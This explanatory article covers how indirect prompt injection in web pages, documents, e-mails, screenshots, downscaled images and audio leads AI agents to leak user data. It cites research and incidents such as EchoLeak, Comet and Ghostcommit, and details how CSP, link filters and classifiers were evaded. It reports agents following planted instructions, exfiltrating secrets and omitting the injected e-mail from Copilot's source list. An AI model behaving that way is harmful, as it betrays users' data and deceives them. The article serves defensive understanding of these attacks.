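# How Untrusted Images, Documents and Web Pages Make AI Agents Leak User Data

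## How can reading a page or an image make an assistant send out private data?

An AI agent is an assistant, built on a language model, that can use tools such as web search, e-mail or file access. People connect agents to their mailboxes, calendars and documents so that the agents can work with what is in them. The same agents also read web pages, attachments and messages from strangers. A stranger can plant instructions in this material, and the agent sometimes follows them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. The instructions may tell the agent to find private data and send it to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration. Images can carry planted instructions too, since many models also take in pictures.

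The agent already has access to the user's private data, so an attacker only has to influence how the agent uses that access. The attacker doesn't need to put a virus on the user's machine or steal a password.

### What the model has in front of it

A language model predicts how a stretch of text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The rest of an agent is ordinary software that engineers call the harness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the harness as the layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and a place to run them. The context is all the text and images the model is given to produce its next output.

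Suppose a user asks for a summary of the week's mail. The harness starts the context with standing instructions from the operator, which is the company that runs the product. It then adds a description of the tools and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that the harness carries out, in this case to fetch recent messages. The harness adds the messages to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer. After a few rounds, the operator's instructions, the user's request, the user's private mail and whatever strangers wrote in that mail are all in one sequence. The strangers' text is untrusted content, meaning anything in the context that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered.

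Developers mark which passages come from the user and which come from a tool, and they train the model to give the user's more weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these labels to identify the source of a passage. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. When they applied the classifiers to planted instructions, the text registered as the role it imitated, whatever its label. The models they studied therefore seem to judge where a passage comes from largely by how it sounds. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest, and the researchers could measure the confusion before the model began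 to respond.

Older software had a similar problem and solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a careless program passes it to the database to execute. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave a slot for the user's entry that the database never treats as a command. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The model has no equivalent slot that would stop it from treating the CV as an instruction, because the recruiter's request and the CV are both just text from which it predicts the next token.

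That argument shows that nothing in the design forces a separation, but it leaves open whether a model could learn one, and researchers measure how far models have got. *ASIDE: Architectural Separation of Instructions and Data* (2025) aims to build the distinction into the model itself. The test it uses has 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to one part or the other, and a model scores well if it follows the added instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data. OpenAI reports that training models to rank instructions by trust level also helps them resist injections in tool outputs. But these models can still fail, and an attacker can keep trying. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation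 that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still called it an unresolved problem, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

### From prompt injection to indirect prompt injection

*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) credits the discovery of this weakness to Preamble, a company that reported it to OpenAI in May 2022. The engineer Riley Goodside drew wider attention to it later that year, and the software developer Simon Willison named it prompt injection, after SQL injection. At the time, most people pictured the attacker as a user trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules.

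Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic description of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker does not type into the chat but plants instructions where the model is likely to retrieve them. They built mock assistants with search, e-mail and an address book, and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, on pages they had prepared. In one demonstration, with the researchers playing the user, Bing Chat drew out the user's name over several turns of friendly conversation and then offered a link containing data from the conversation. The planted text specified the goal and let the model choose how to persuade the user. The leak depended on the user talking to the chatbot and clicking the link. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw assistants that would read mail, look up personal data and send messages without human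 involvement, which fairly describes the agents people use now.

Companies now describe the attack in terms borrowed from fraud. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it social engineering aimed at an AI, which is possible because conversations that once had two parties now include content from many. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective attacks in the wild look increasingly like social engineering and less like a direct order to ignore earlier instructions. If so, an attack may contain no telltale phrase to search for.

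### Three conditions for a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that must all hold before an agent following a stranger's instructions can leak data. The agent must have access to private data, be exposed to untrusted content, and have a way to send the private data out.

Each condition is necessary for a simple reason. Without private data there is nothing worth sending. Without untrusted content the attacker has no means of asking. Without an outward channel the model can obey the attacker completely and the data still goes nowhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works this through with an invented assistant called Email-Bot, which reads a spam message containing instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. Meta gives three ways to stop it:

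- Email-Bot processes messages only from trusted senders, so the spam never enters the context.
- Email-Bot runs without access to real mail, for instance in a test environment, so the instructions find nothing to collect.
- Email-Bot sends new messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft, so the collected mail stays put.

Meta's rule, which follows from the example, is that until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session, and an agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing things as well as communicating. Meta also allows an agent's properties to change during a session. The agent can browse the open web first and then open internal files, provided it loses the ability to communicate before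 it opens them, because planted text from the browsing stage may still be in the context.

The logic is sound, but one of the conditions has to be really absent, and that is hard to arrange. A message from a trusted friend may contain text forwarded from a stranger. The user's own request may include something private even if the agent can't open any files. Meta itself warns that a person asked to approve a draft may approve it without looking.

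Checking each tool separately can't show whether an agent meets these conditions. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, and users combine those services as they like. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a chain in which one service retrieves a web page and another can read local files. Both work correctly, and every message between them is well formed, but together in one agent they form a path from a stranger's text to a private file and then to the network.

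### Why asking for a page also sends something

The outward channel is the easiest of the three conditions to overlook, because people tend to think of opening a web page as receiving information, though it also sends some. One part of a web address names the server to contact, and the rest specifies what the visitor wants from it. For example, the address of a search results page usually contains the search words, because that is how they reached the search engine. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly record the addresses visitors request. Whoever runs the server can read those logs, including anything that was put into an address. This is true even if the requested page does not exist, because the server still receives the request.

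Web developers have long known that it is risky to put sensitive details in a web address. *CWE-598*, a 2006 entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that these details can end up in server logs, in the browser's history and on other websites, since browsers tell a site which page a visitor came from. The entry covers sites that carelessly expose their own users' data, and it advises sending such details in the body of the request instead. That doesn't prevent exfiltration, because the person who wants the data owns the server that receives the request.

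An agent may request a web address through a tool for fetching pages. The chat program may also make requests when it renders, or displays, an answer, because it has to load any images the answer refers to. OpenAI notes that such requests can run in the background, so the user may never notice them. Researchers call a leak zero-click when it needs no click beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Because loading a page or image involves sending a request, a tool that only reads can satisfy Willison's third condition, and data may still leak after an owner has disabled e-mail and file sharing.

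### An example from request to log entry

Nora, a hypothetical user, wants a new boiler. She asks her assistant to compare the websites of three local installers with the budget she and her brother agreed on by e-mail. The assistant can search her mail and fetch web pages.

The model first calls the mail tool, and the harness adds the brother's message, with the figure in it, to the context. Next it calls the page tool for each installer. The third site lets visitors post reviews, and one review contains instructions for any AI that reads the page to visit another address with the customer's budget included in it. Nora would have dismissed the review as clutter, but it is in the model's context, a few hundred words below her request, and this time the model treats the instructions as part of its task.

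The model writes one more tool call. Like the three before it, the call is a request to fetch a page, and the harness carries it out. The requested address contains Nora's budget, and the reviewer's server logs that address with the time. The server returns a blank page. The model finishes the comparison, which is good, and Nora sees no sign that a fourth site was involved.

The mail tool returned the right message, and the page tool fetched the address the model requested. The data leaked because the model mistook a stranger's text for what Nora wanted, and no rule outside the model limited which addresses it could request.

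### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so staff had given it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file where the compiler should put debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same system directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

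The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy favoured fixing this with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing records could not make the compiler write to them.

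Nora's assistant was a deputy in the same position. It had her authority to read her mail, the reviewer had none, and the reviewer's text steered it anyway. David C adopts the comparison but calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare's programmers could, in principle, state for every write whose authority applied. A model produces a tool call from the whole context at once, and the call carries no record of which passage prompted it. (Taint tracking, which labels data by its source and carries the labels along, is an attempt to supply that record from outside the model.)

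David C advises designers to assume that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the assistant would have lost access to Nora's mail as soon as it opened a page with public reviews. It would have been safe, but it could not have done the comparison the way she asked.

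### The way in and the way out

This kind of leak needs a way in, through which a stranger's text reaches the model, and a way out, through which private data reaches a stranger. In Nora's case, the way in was a review and the way out was the page tool. Analysts of ordinary software make a similar distinction between what MITRE calls sources, where input originates, and sinks, where data interacts with an outside component.

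Defenders can try to keep planted text from influencing the model, but nobody can guarantee that the model will never follow it. They can also control what leaves, because outgoing requests pass through conventional software that can apply a fixed rule to every request, regardless of how the planted text has affected the model. A rule enforced outside the model that limits where data may be sent is called egress control. Vendors have mostly focused on controlling what leaves. Willison listed seventeen reported cases from April 2023 to June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others, and observed that the vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by restricting the route by which data left.

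This kind of fix doesn't make the model any harder to mislead. Planted text can still distort the summary a user reads. If the agent has permission to change or delete files, the text can also lead it to do damage without sending data to anyone.

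## How do planted instructions get in through pages, documents and images?

Anyone could have read the review that misled Nora's assistant. Many planted instructions are harder to spot because the person and the model see different versions of the same content. The person sees a web page as the browser lays it out, while the model may get plain text extracted from the page's code, a screenshot, or a smaller copy of a picture. These versions usually match closely, but where they differ, an attacker can plant instructions that the model will read while the person's version still looks normal.

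### Web pages

A browser displays only part of what a web server sends. The page's code also holds comments that programmers leave for one another, metadata that describes the page to search engines, and sometimes text in tiny type or in the same colour as the background. The server also sends headers, short technical lines meant for the browser, before the page itself. Depending on how the agent's software prepares the page, the model may receive text that no visitor would see.

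In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted where real websites put planted instructions. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases and added pages from two services that scan the internet for servers. After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they had 15,387 planted instructions. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, and just over half of all the instructions were in headers. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, but when the researchers opened those pages, visitors could see only 236 of them. About a third were gone by then, and most of the rest were in low-contrast colours, behind another element, outside the visible area or in tiny type.

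Only 13 of the 15,387 planted instructions were meant to extract confidential information. Nine targeted the agent's own standing instructions and four targeted secrets. Site operators had written almost four in five of the total, often to spoil the output of programs that copy their pages, to forbid reuse or to catch bots. The count is good evidence of where people put text for machines, but it is weaker evidence of how many attackers are trying to steal data, because a search for known phrases would miss an attack that reads like an ordinary request, which is the kind OpenAI considers most effective.

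Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether a page's format affects how often models follow planted instructions. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the instructions, in four formats, and asked for a summary. When given plain text extracted from the page, the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs, and the smallest models did so in 8%. The overall rate was 1.1% with either the page's code or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the server's complete response, the only format that includes headers.

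Extraction removes the styling, so a line in invisible type looks the same to the model as a headline, while the code preserves evidence that someone hid the line. Page length also explains part of the gap, since pages in full code are long and 20% to 26% of the runs with code or complete responses failed because the page was too big for the model. The models had no tools in this test, so a successful injection could spoil a summary but could not send data anywhere.

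*SnapGuard* (2026) describes web agents that work only from screenshots of the displayed page and never receive its code. Instructions hidden in comments or headers can't reach these agents, because neither appears in a screenshot, but faint text can if it leaves some trace in the image.

### Documents

A PDF can contain instructions for drawing each page and a separate layer of text that software uses for searching, copying and reading aloud. The two can differ, so an assistant that works from the text layer may read something different from what a person sees on the page. Word-processor files can also hold text that doesn't appear on the printed page, such as comments, earlier revisions, and properties like the title and author.

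Howard (2026) tried this with an algebra quiz in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. In one version, the text layer also contained a sixth question and several odd requests, including one for the AI to identify itself. Howard gave each version to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and asked for a complete answer sheet, without mentioning hidden text.

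Both assistants solved the sixth question, but neither complied with the odd requests. Claude noted that the question was in the text layer and not on the page, and included it "for completeness". Codex solved it even though it had first written that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not as instructions.

Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and the extra algebra problem was harmless. But the assistants noticed the hidden text and rejected instructions that looked out of place in a quiz, while following those that looked like part of the task. An attacker seeking private data would presumably try to make the request fit the task too.

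### E-mails, web forms and support tickets

Most e-mail uses HTML, as web pages do, so attackers can hide text in it the same way. They also need only a person's address to put a message in the mailbox. The recipient may never open it, but an assistant that searches the mailbox may read it weeks later while answering a question about something else. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got its instructions in this way.

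Criminals have started hiding instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that Barracuda, an email security company, had found such instructions in real phishing messages, along with the usual bait for people. The messages show that attackers consider the method worth trying, but not that any assistant obeyed.

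Web forms let the public write directly into a company's database. Suppose a stranger fills in the enquiry box on a furniture maker's website and includes a few lines of instructions for an AI. The form stores the text next to genuine enquiries. When a sales employee asks an agent to summarise the new leads, the agent loads the record using the employee's access to the customer database. The model receives the whole message, including the planted instructions, while the employee sees only a name and the first few words in a list.

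By then the stranger's text looks like company data because it came from the company's own system. Blocking the agent from the open web wouldn't keep it out. Researchers used such a form in ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce.

Support tickets can carry planted instructions in the same way. The agents that handle them have to read messages from strangers, and they often have access to customer records so that they can resolve complaints. Khodayari and colleagues judged that the few planted instructions seeking confidential data were aimed mainly at customer-support agents.

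### Content that the software loads by itself

In August 2025, the browser maker Brave described an attack on Comet, a browser from Perplexity with a built-in assistant. The attack took place when a user asked for a summary of a page, so the user knew the assistant would read it. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, according to *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025). Instructions on the page could then direct the assistant to the user's e-mail.

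Brave's researchers later found that Fellou, another browser with an assistant, required even less from the user. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib report that asking Fellou to go to a website was enough to make it send the page's content to the model. Fellou somewhat resisted hidden instructions but trusted visible ones, so an attacker could leave the text in plain view. The researchers reported the problem to Fellou in August 2025 and published it that October.

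Link previews can bring in planted instructions even when nobody asks the agent to read the page. When someone pastes a link into a chat, the chat program often fetches the page and displays a small card with a title, a description and a picture, taken from metadata that the site's owner writes for this purpose. The card may cut the description short, and if the program prepares the preview only for the model, the person sees no card at all. If the full description enters the model's context, so does any instruction in it.

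Khodayari and colleagues found 221 planted instructions in page metadata, many in the tags used for link previews. They suggest that such text could spread to other services that reuse the metadata. A later experiment, Silent Egress, tested link previews as a way to get planted instructions into an agent.

Being careful about what to open does not protect against content that loads automatically. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers let an assistant open sites or read e-mail only when the user explicitly asks, and that they keep such sessions separate from ordinary browsing. That would have prevented Fellou's behaviour, but it would not have protected the Comet user who explicitly asked for a summary.

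### Text in pictures

Models that accept images can read the words in them much as they read typed text. A filter that checks only typed text won't catch an instruction in a photograph, and a person may think the words are just part of the scene.

A model can read a planted instruction without following it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested this with pictures of a tiger. The researchers added text telling each model to leave something out of its answer, then asked what the picture showed. All the models could read the text when asked to, but only the larger ones, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, followed it. But in Khodayari and colleagues' test with web pages, the smallest models followed planted text most often.

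The harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools, can matter more than the model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an attack on AI coding tools demonstrated by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team. The team proposed a change to a software project that added a picture containing instructions and a guidance file pointing to it. Coding tools load such files to learn a project's conventions. A human reviewer would probably read the code and skip the picture.

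When a developer later gave the agent an ordinary task, it followed the instructions in the picture. It read the project's secrets and wrote them into the code in disguised form, where a thief could collect them. Claude Sonnet did this in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model read the instructions and refused, and Claude Code refused with every other model tested. The demonstration was a proof of concept on real products, not a theft from a working project.

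### Near-invisible text in Comet's screenshots

Comet users can take a screenshot of a website and ask the assistant about it. On October 1, 2025, Brave reported to Perplexity that this feature let in instructions that people could hardly see. Chaikin and Sahib published the details three weeks later.

Chaikin and Sahib put text on a web page in a colour so close to the background that a person would see only a plain picture. When the user took a screenshot, the Comet browser extracted the words and passed them to the model with the user's question, without marking them as coming from the page. The model treated them as commands and used the browser's tools to carry them out. Chaikin and Sahib think a separate text-recognition program may have read the screenshot, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code is not public.

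People don't notice a faint difference in colour, but software that looks for edges may detect it because the pixel values still differ. So although the screenshot accurately copied the user's screen, the user had no practical way to check it. A defence that cleaned the page's text would have missed the instructions because they arrived as an image.

Brave competes with Perplexity in the browser market, but it tested the product that people were using. Chaikin and Sahib describe the assistant misusing its tools but don't report that any specific data leaked. They warn that an assistant with the user's logins could reach banks, e-mail and company systems. The warning is plausible, since an audit of Comet by the security company Trail of Bits found four injection techniques that could make the assistant send out private Gmail data. Those techniques imitated security checks, system instructions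 and user requests.

### Images that change when software shrinks them

Phone pictures can be thousands of pixels wide, and many products shrink them before passing them to a model, partly to reduce computation. In Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the planted instructions were illegible in the picture the user uploaded and became legible only in the smaller copy the software made for the model.

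Software shrinks a picture by calculating each new pixel from a few pixels of the original, a process called resampling. This usually loses little of importance because neighbouring pixels are much alike, but it can distort fine patterns. Such distortion, called aliasing, is why a striped shirt on television sometimes shows broad ripples that aren't in the cloth: the camera takes too few samples across each stripe. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, recording a repeating pattern faithfully takes more than two samples per repetition. Below that rate, different patterns can produce the same samples, and a coarse shape that nobody would notice in the large picture can appear in the small one. Someone who controls the fine detail of the original can therefore influence the coarse shapes in the copy, which can include letters.

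Trail of Bits showed a complete leak with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps, using a default configuration that approved every tool call automatically. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. Gemini CLI displayed no preview, so the user never saw the smaller copy in which the instructions were legible. The model followed the instructions, and Zapier e-mailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

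The researchers also got image-scaling attacks to work on these products:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's website, and its programming interface through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original picture, but the model worked from the smaller copy, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model used.

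Products shrink images in different ways, so Trail of Bits had to tailor its pictures to each product. But the researchers advise against looking for a safer shrinking method, because the weakness isn't limited to the methods they tested. They would prefer that products limit the size of uploads and not shrink images. If a product must alter an image, they say it should show the user exactly what the model will receive, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. They most strongly recommend that products never let text in an image start a sensitive tool call unless the user confirms it.

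A confirmation step protects users better than a preview. A preview helps only if someone looks at it, and nobody looks at previews of the pictures an agent loads while browsing on its own. A confirmation step works however the instruction arrived, and it would have interrupted the calendar leak just before the e-mail went out. Its weakness is that people approve things without reading them, as Meta noted about drafts.

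Laboratory work since then has tested how reliable these images are. *Chameleon* (2025) adjusted its images according to the target model's responses and reported success in 84.5% of attempts, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting an image as a success only if the model could read the hidden text after the image was shrunk but not at full size.

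Across 300 images and four commercial models, Zhao and colleagues' images passed this test 58.75% of the time under extreme shrinking and 5.60% under the mildest shrinking they tried. In a separate trial with two web agents, one reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs and the other in 30.33%, but each took a harmful action in only about 4%. The comparison images led to such actions in about 2% of runs, so the images with hidden instructions added very little. The calendar leak at Trail of Bits shows what one image can do when the tools need no approval, but Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest that the leak is a poor guide to how often an agent will obey.

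Zhao and colleagues also tested defences. Blurring, compressing or otherwise reprocessing the images made almost no difference. A consistency check worked better. Software compared each full-size image with several smaller versions and rejected the image if words appeared only in the smaller ones. On 70 attack images, the check cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of 70 clean images. It was less effective but still useful when the attacker could adapt to it. The check has to examine each image ten times, and they didn't measure how much this would slow a product down.

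### Perturbed images

An attacker can also steer a model with an image that contains no text. They make small changes to the pixels, calculating how each one affects the model, until the image pushes the model towards the output they want. The model responds to patterns that mean nothing to people, who see an ordinary picture, perhaps with some odd texture.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied this idea to planted instructions in 2023, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. Their altered inputs made a model write the attacker's instruction into its own reply, which then influenced the rest of the conversation. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that this work consisted of proof-of-concept cases on two models and that people could notice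 the alterations.

Agents that operate a computer raise the stakes, because a chosen output can be a command. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, placed altered patches on web pages that they controlled and had agents visit the pages during harmless tasks. The attacks aimed to make the agent copy private files, change settings or stop services. The researchers ran 600 cases on five small open models and measured three stages separately:

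| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model produced the attacker's text | 84.5% |
| The harness recognised it as the intended action | 47.0% |
| The computer's files or services changed as intended | 20.3% |

Results varied widely between models. One model produced the attacker's text every time, but its agent never completed the action. Another completed the attack in 55.8% of cases. In one successful attack, the agent copied the file and then returned to the user's task, so the user might not have noticed.

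The tests favoured the attacker because Liu and colleagues trained each patch on the model it would attack and fixed its position on the page. The target text appeared in 11 of 12 trials at that position, but in none of 96 trials at nearby positions. An advertisement that shifts when a page loads would probably defeat such a patch. Some of the tests involved confidential files, but success meant copying a file to another folder on the same machine, so no data left it. The evidence for perturbed images is therefore weaker than for readable text in images, which has worked on several products that people use.

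### Sound

Voice assistants that process speech directly, without first transcribing it, have the same weakness. A person hears a meeting recording or a piece of music, while the model receives a signal with small alterations that steer its reply. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk on the image-scaling work, listed audio processing among the other conversions that could let instructions in.

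Chen and colleagues built such recordings, with alterations that sound like the natural echo of a room. The attacker could change the recording but didn't know what the user would ask about it. Across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on user requests not used to make the recordings. One model was much harder to attack than the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of sounds, which left less room for alterations.

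In the test closest to a data leak, the recording contained instructions to look up the user's calendar and e-mail the entries to someone else. The attack worked in 95% of trials on one model, 83% on a second and 59% on a third. The rate was lowest on the third model because it often required the user's confirmation before sending the e-mail.

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI through the companies' programming interfaces. The agents misused tools in 58%, 65% and 41% of attempts. These were real services, but the researchers supplied the tools and used only recordings that had already worked on a model they ran themselves. They had access to that model's inner workings because companies publish some of their voice models or close relatives of them. Chen and colleagues reported the weakness to both companies. They also asked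 one of the openly available models to check its own replies for signs of injection, and it caught 28% of the attacks.

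## How does displaying an answer send data out?

A chat program can leak data even when its model has no tool for sending anything. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who wrote *Trust No AI*, demonstrated this in 2023 with Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open. His Embrace The Red blog post *Bing Chat* describes a test page that held planted instructions and a secret. A user opened the page and started chatting. A couple of exchanges later, Bing Chat's answer included an image, and Rehberger's server logged a request containing the secret and a short summary of the page and the conversation. The user had not clicked on anything. Rehberger built in the delay to show that planted text could keep steering a conversation, and he noted that an attacker could plant such text in a reader's comment or an advertisement.

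### Why the browser requests the image

A language model produces text, so chat programs give it a way to describe formatting in text. Most use markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To put a picture in an answer, the model writes a short piece of markdown containing the picture's web address. The picture itself stays on whatever server the address names until the chat program fetches it. A leak through an image happens in five steps:

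1. Planted instructions lead the model to write an image reference. The address names the attacker's server and includes private data from the context.
2. The harness passes the text to the chat window. The model hasn't made a tool call, so checks on tool calls don't apply.
3. The chat window renders the answer by converting the markdown to HTML, the language of web pages. The reference becomes an image element.
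4. The browser needs the picture to display the page, so it requests the address immediately.
5. The attacker's server logs the address, including the data. The server can return a real picture, an invisible one or nothing at all.

Browsers load images without asking the user because web pages have always been able to include images from other servers. That is reasonable when the page's author chose the images. But in a chat answer, the model writes the image's address, and a stranger's text may have influenced what it wrote.

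Marketers have long used the same browser behaviour in e-mail. They include an invisible image, and when it loads they know that someone has opened the message. They learn little else, because they write the image's address before sending the message. A model writes the address after reading the user's data, so the address can contain anything in the model's context.

The request in step 4 comes from the user's own computer, so it would not pass through a firewall around the servers that run the model. To stop the leak, the developer has to either remove the image reference before the browser gets it or tell the browser not to load the image.

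One address can hold only a limited amount of text. Rehberger's planted instructions asked for a summary of about 200 characters. But passwords and security codes are much shorter, and a later attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork used image addresses to send out links to whole files.

### Why a link usually needs a click

A link in an answer can contain private data in the same way, but the browser requests the address only if the user clicks. The attacker can use the planted text to give the user a reason to click. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes a leak that the AI security company PromptArmor found in Slack's assistant in August 2024. A user who asked for a password-like key stored in a private channel saw what looked like an error message with a link to log in again. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker.

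A user could inspect a link's address before clicking, but few people check where a login link goes. After researchers found a similar leak in Amazon Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses, Amazon stopped the assistant from producing links at all, as Willison noted in January 2024. This prevents leaks through clicked links, but users also lose links they would have wanted, such as those to an answer's sources.

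### Microsoft's and OpenAI's first fixes

Rehberger reported the Bing Chat leak to Microsoft on April 8, 2023. Microsoft told Rehberger on June 15 that it had fixed the leak, and Rehberger's old tests no longer worked. Microsoft didn't describe the whole fix, but one part, visible in the browser, was a content security policy (CSP), a website's rule for where the browser may load images and other resources from. Bing Chat's policy allowed images from four Bing domains, so the chatbot could still display pictures it had created. If the model wrote a reference to an image on any other server, the browser would block the request.

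A CSP covers only the web page that comes with it, so Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat did not protect its Azure AI Playground, a workbench for developers. Rehberger found the same leak there and reported it on July 24, 2023. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* says that Microsoft completed a fix on September 13, apparently by altering image references so that the program no longer recognised them as images.

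OpenAI took longer. Rehberger reported the image leak in ChatGPT on April 9, 2023. The risk was growing because OpenAI was adding plugins, which let ChatGPT read websites and use other services. *ChatGPT Plugins* showed that a malicious website could get ChatGPT to send out the earlier conversation through an image. OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

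Rehberger credits Roman Samoilenko with finding the weakness a few days earlier. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes Samoilenko's version, in which a website added instructions to text that a visitor copied, and the visitor pasted them into ChatGPT without noticing.

In December 2023, OpenAI began to limit the leak by checking each image address before the browser loaded it. At first this protected only ChatGPT's website. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the iPhone app still lacked the check because OpenAI had built it into the software on the user's device and would have to add it to each app separately. A year later, Anthropic fixed an image leak in Claude's iPhone app that Rehberger had also reported.

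Screens that ordinary users never see can leak data too. PromptArmor found that the page where developers review their applications' logs on OpenAI's platform loaded images from the models' answers. A developer who blocked images in an application could still trigger the leak by opening its log.

### EchoLeak: one e-mail and four safeguards

By 2025 Microsoft had put several safeguards into Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. Although only employees can use Copilot, an outsider can get text into that context by e-mailing an employee.

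EchoLeak, an attack by researchers at Aim Security, began with such an e-mail, which the employee didn't have to open. The e-mail covered several common work subjects, such as leave of absence and onboarding, so that Copilot's search was likely to find it. When the employee later asked about one of them, the e-mail entered the context alongside internal documents, and the model followed its instructions.

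*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how each of four safeguards failed to stop the leak.

The first was a classifier, a program that tries to recognise planted instructions before they reach the model. It missed the e-mail because the instructions seemed meant for the employee and never mentioned AI. Ravia points out that developers have few good collections of real injections for training such classifiers, and an injection can be about any subject, in any style or language.

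Copilot's software also removed links to outside websites from the model's answers. But markdown has more than one notation for a link, and the filter recognised only some of them. The researchers could therefore use a notation it missed to create a link that leaked data if the employee clicked it.

To remove the need for a click, the attack made the model write an image reference instead of a link. Copilot's software was supposed to remove external images as well as links, but both safeguards had the same gap in how they handled markdown, so the attack got past both.

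The remaining obstacle was the CSP, which made the browser refuse to load the image because the researchers' server wasn't on Copilot's list of permitted domains. But the list had 29 different entries, up from the four Rehberger had seen for Bing Chat, and some entries covered every server under a domain. The researchers looked for a permitted server that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They also found a Teams server that worked without an invitation.

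The browser contacted Teams, which the CSP permitted, and Teams then contacted the researchers' server, passing on the private data in the address. A CSP controls which servers the browser may contact, but not what those servers do next.

The employee would have had little chance of working out what had happened. Copilot normally lists the sources it used, but the text of the e-mail also made the model omit the e-mail from that list.

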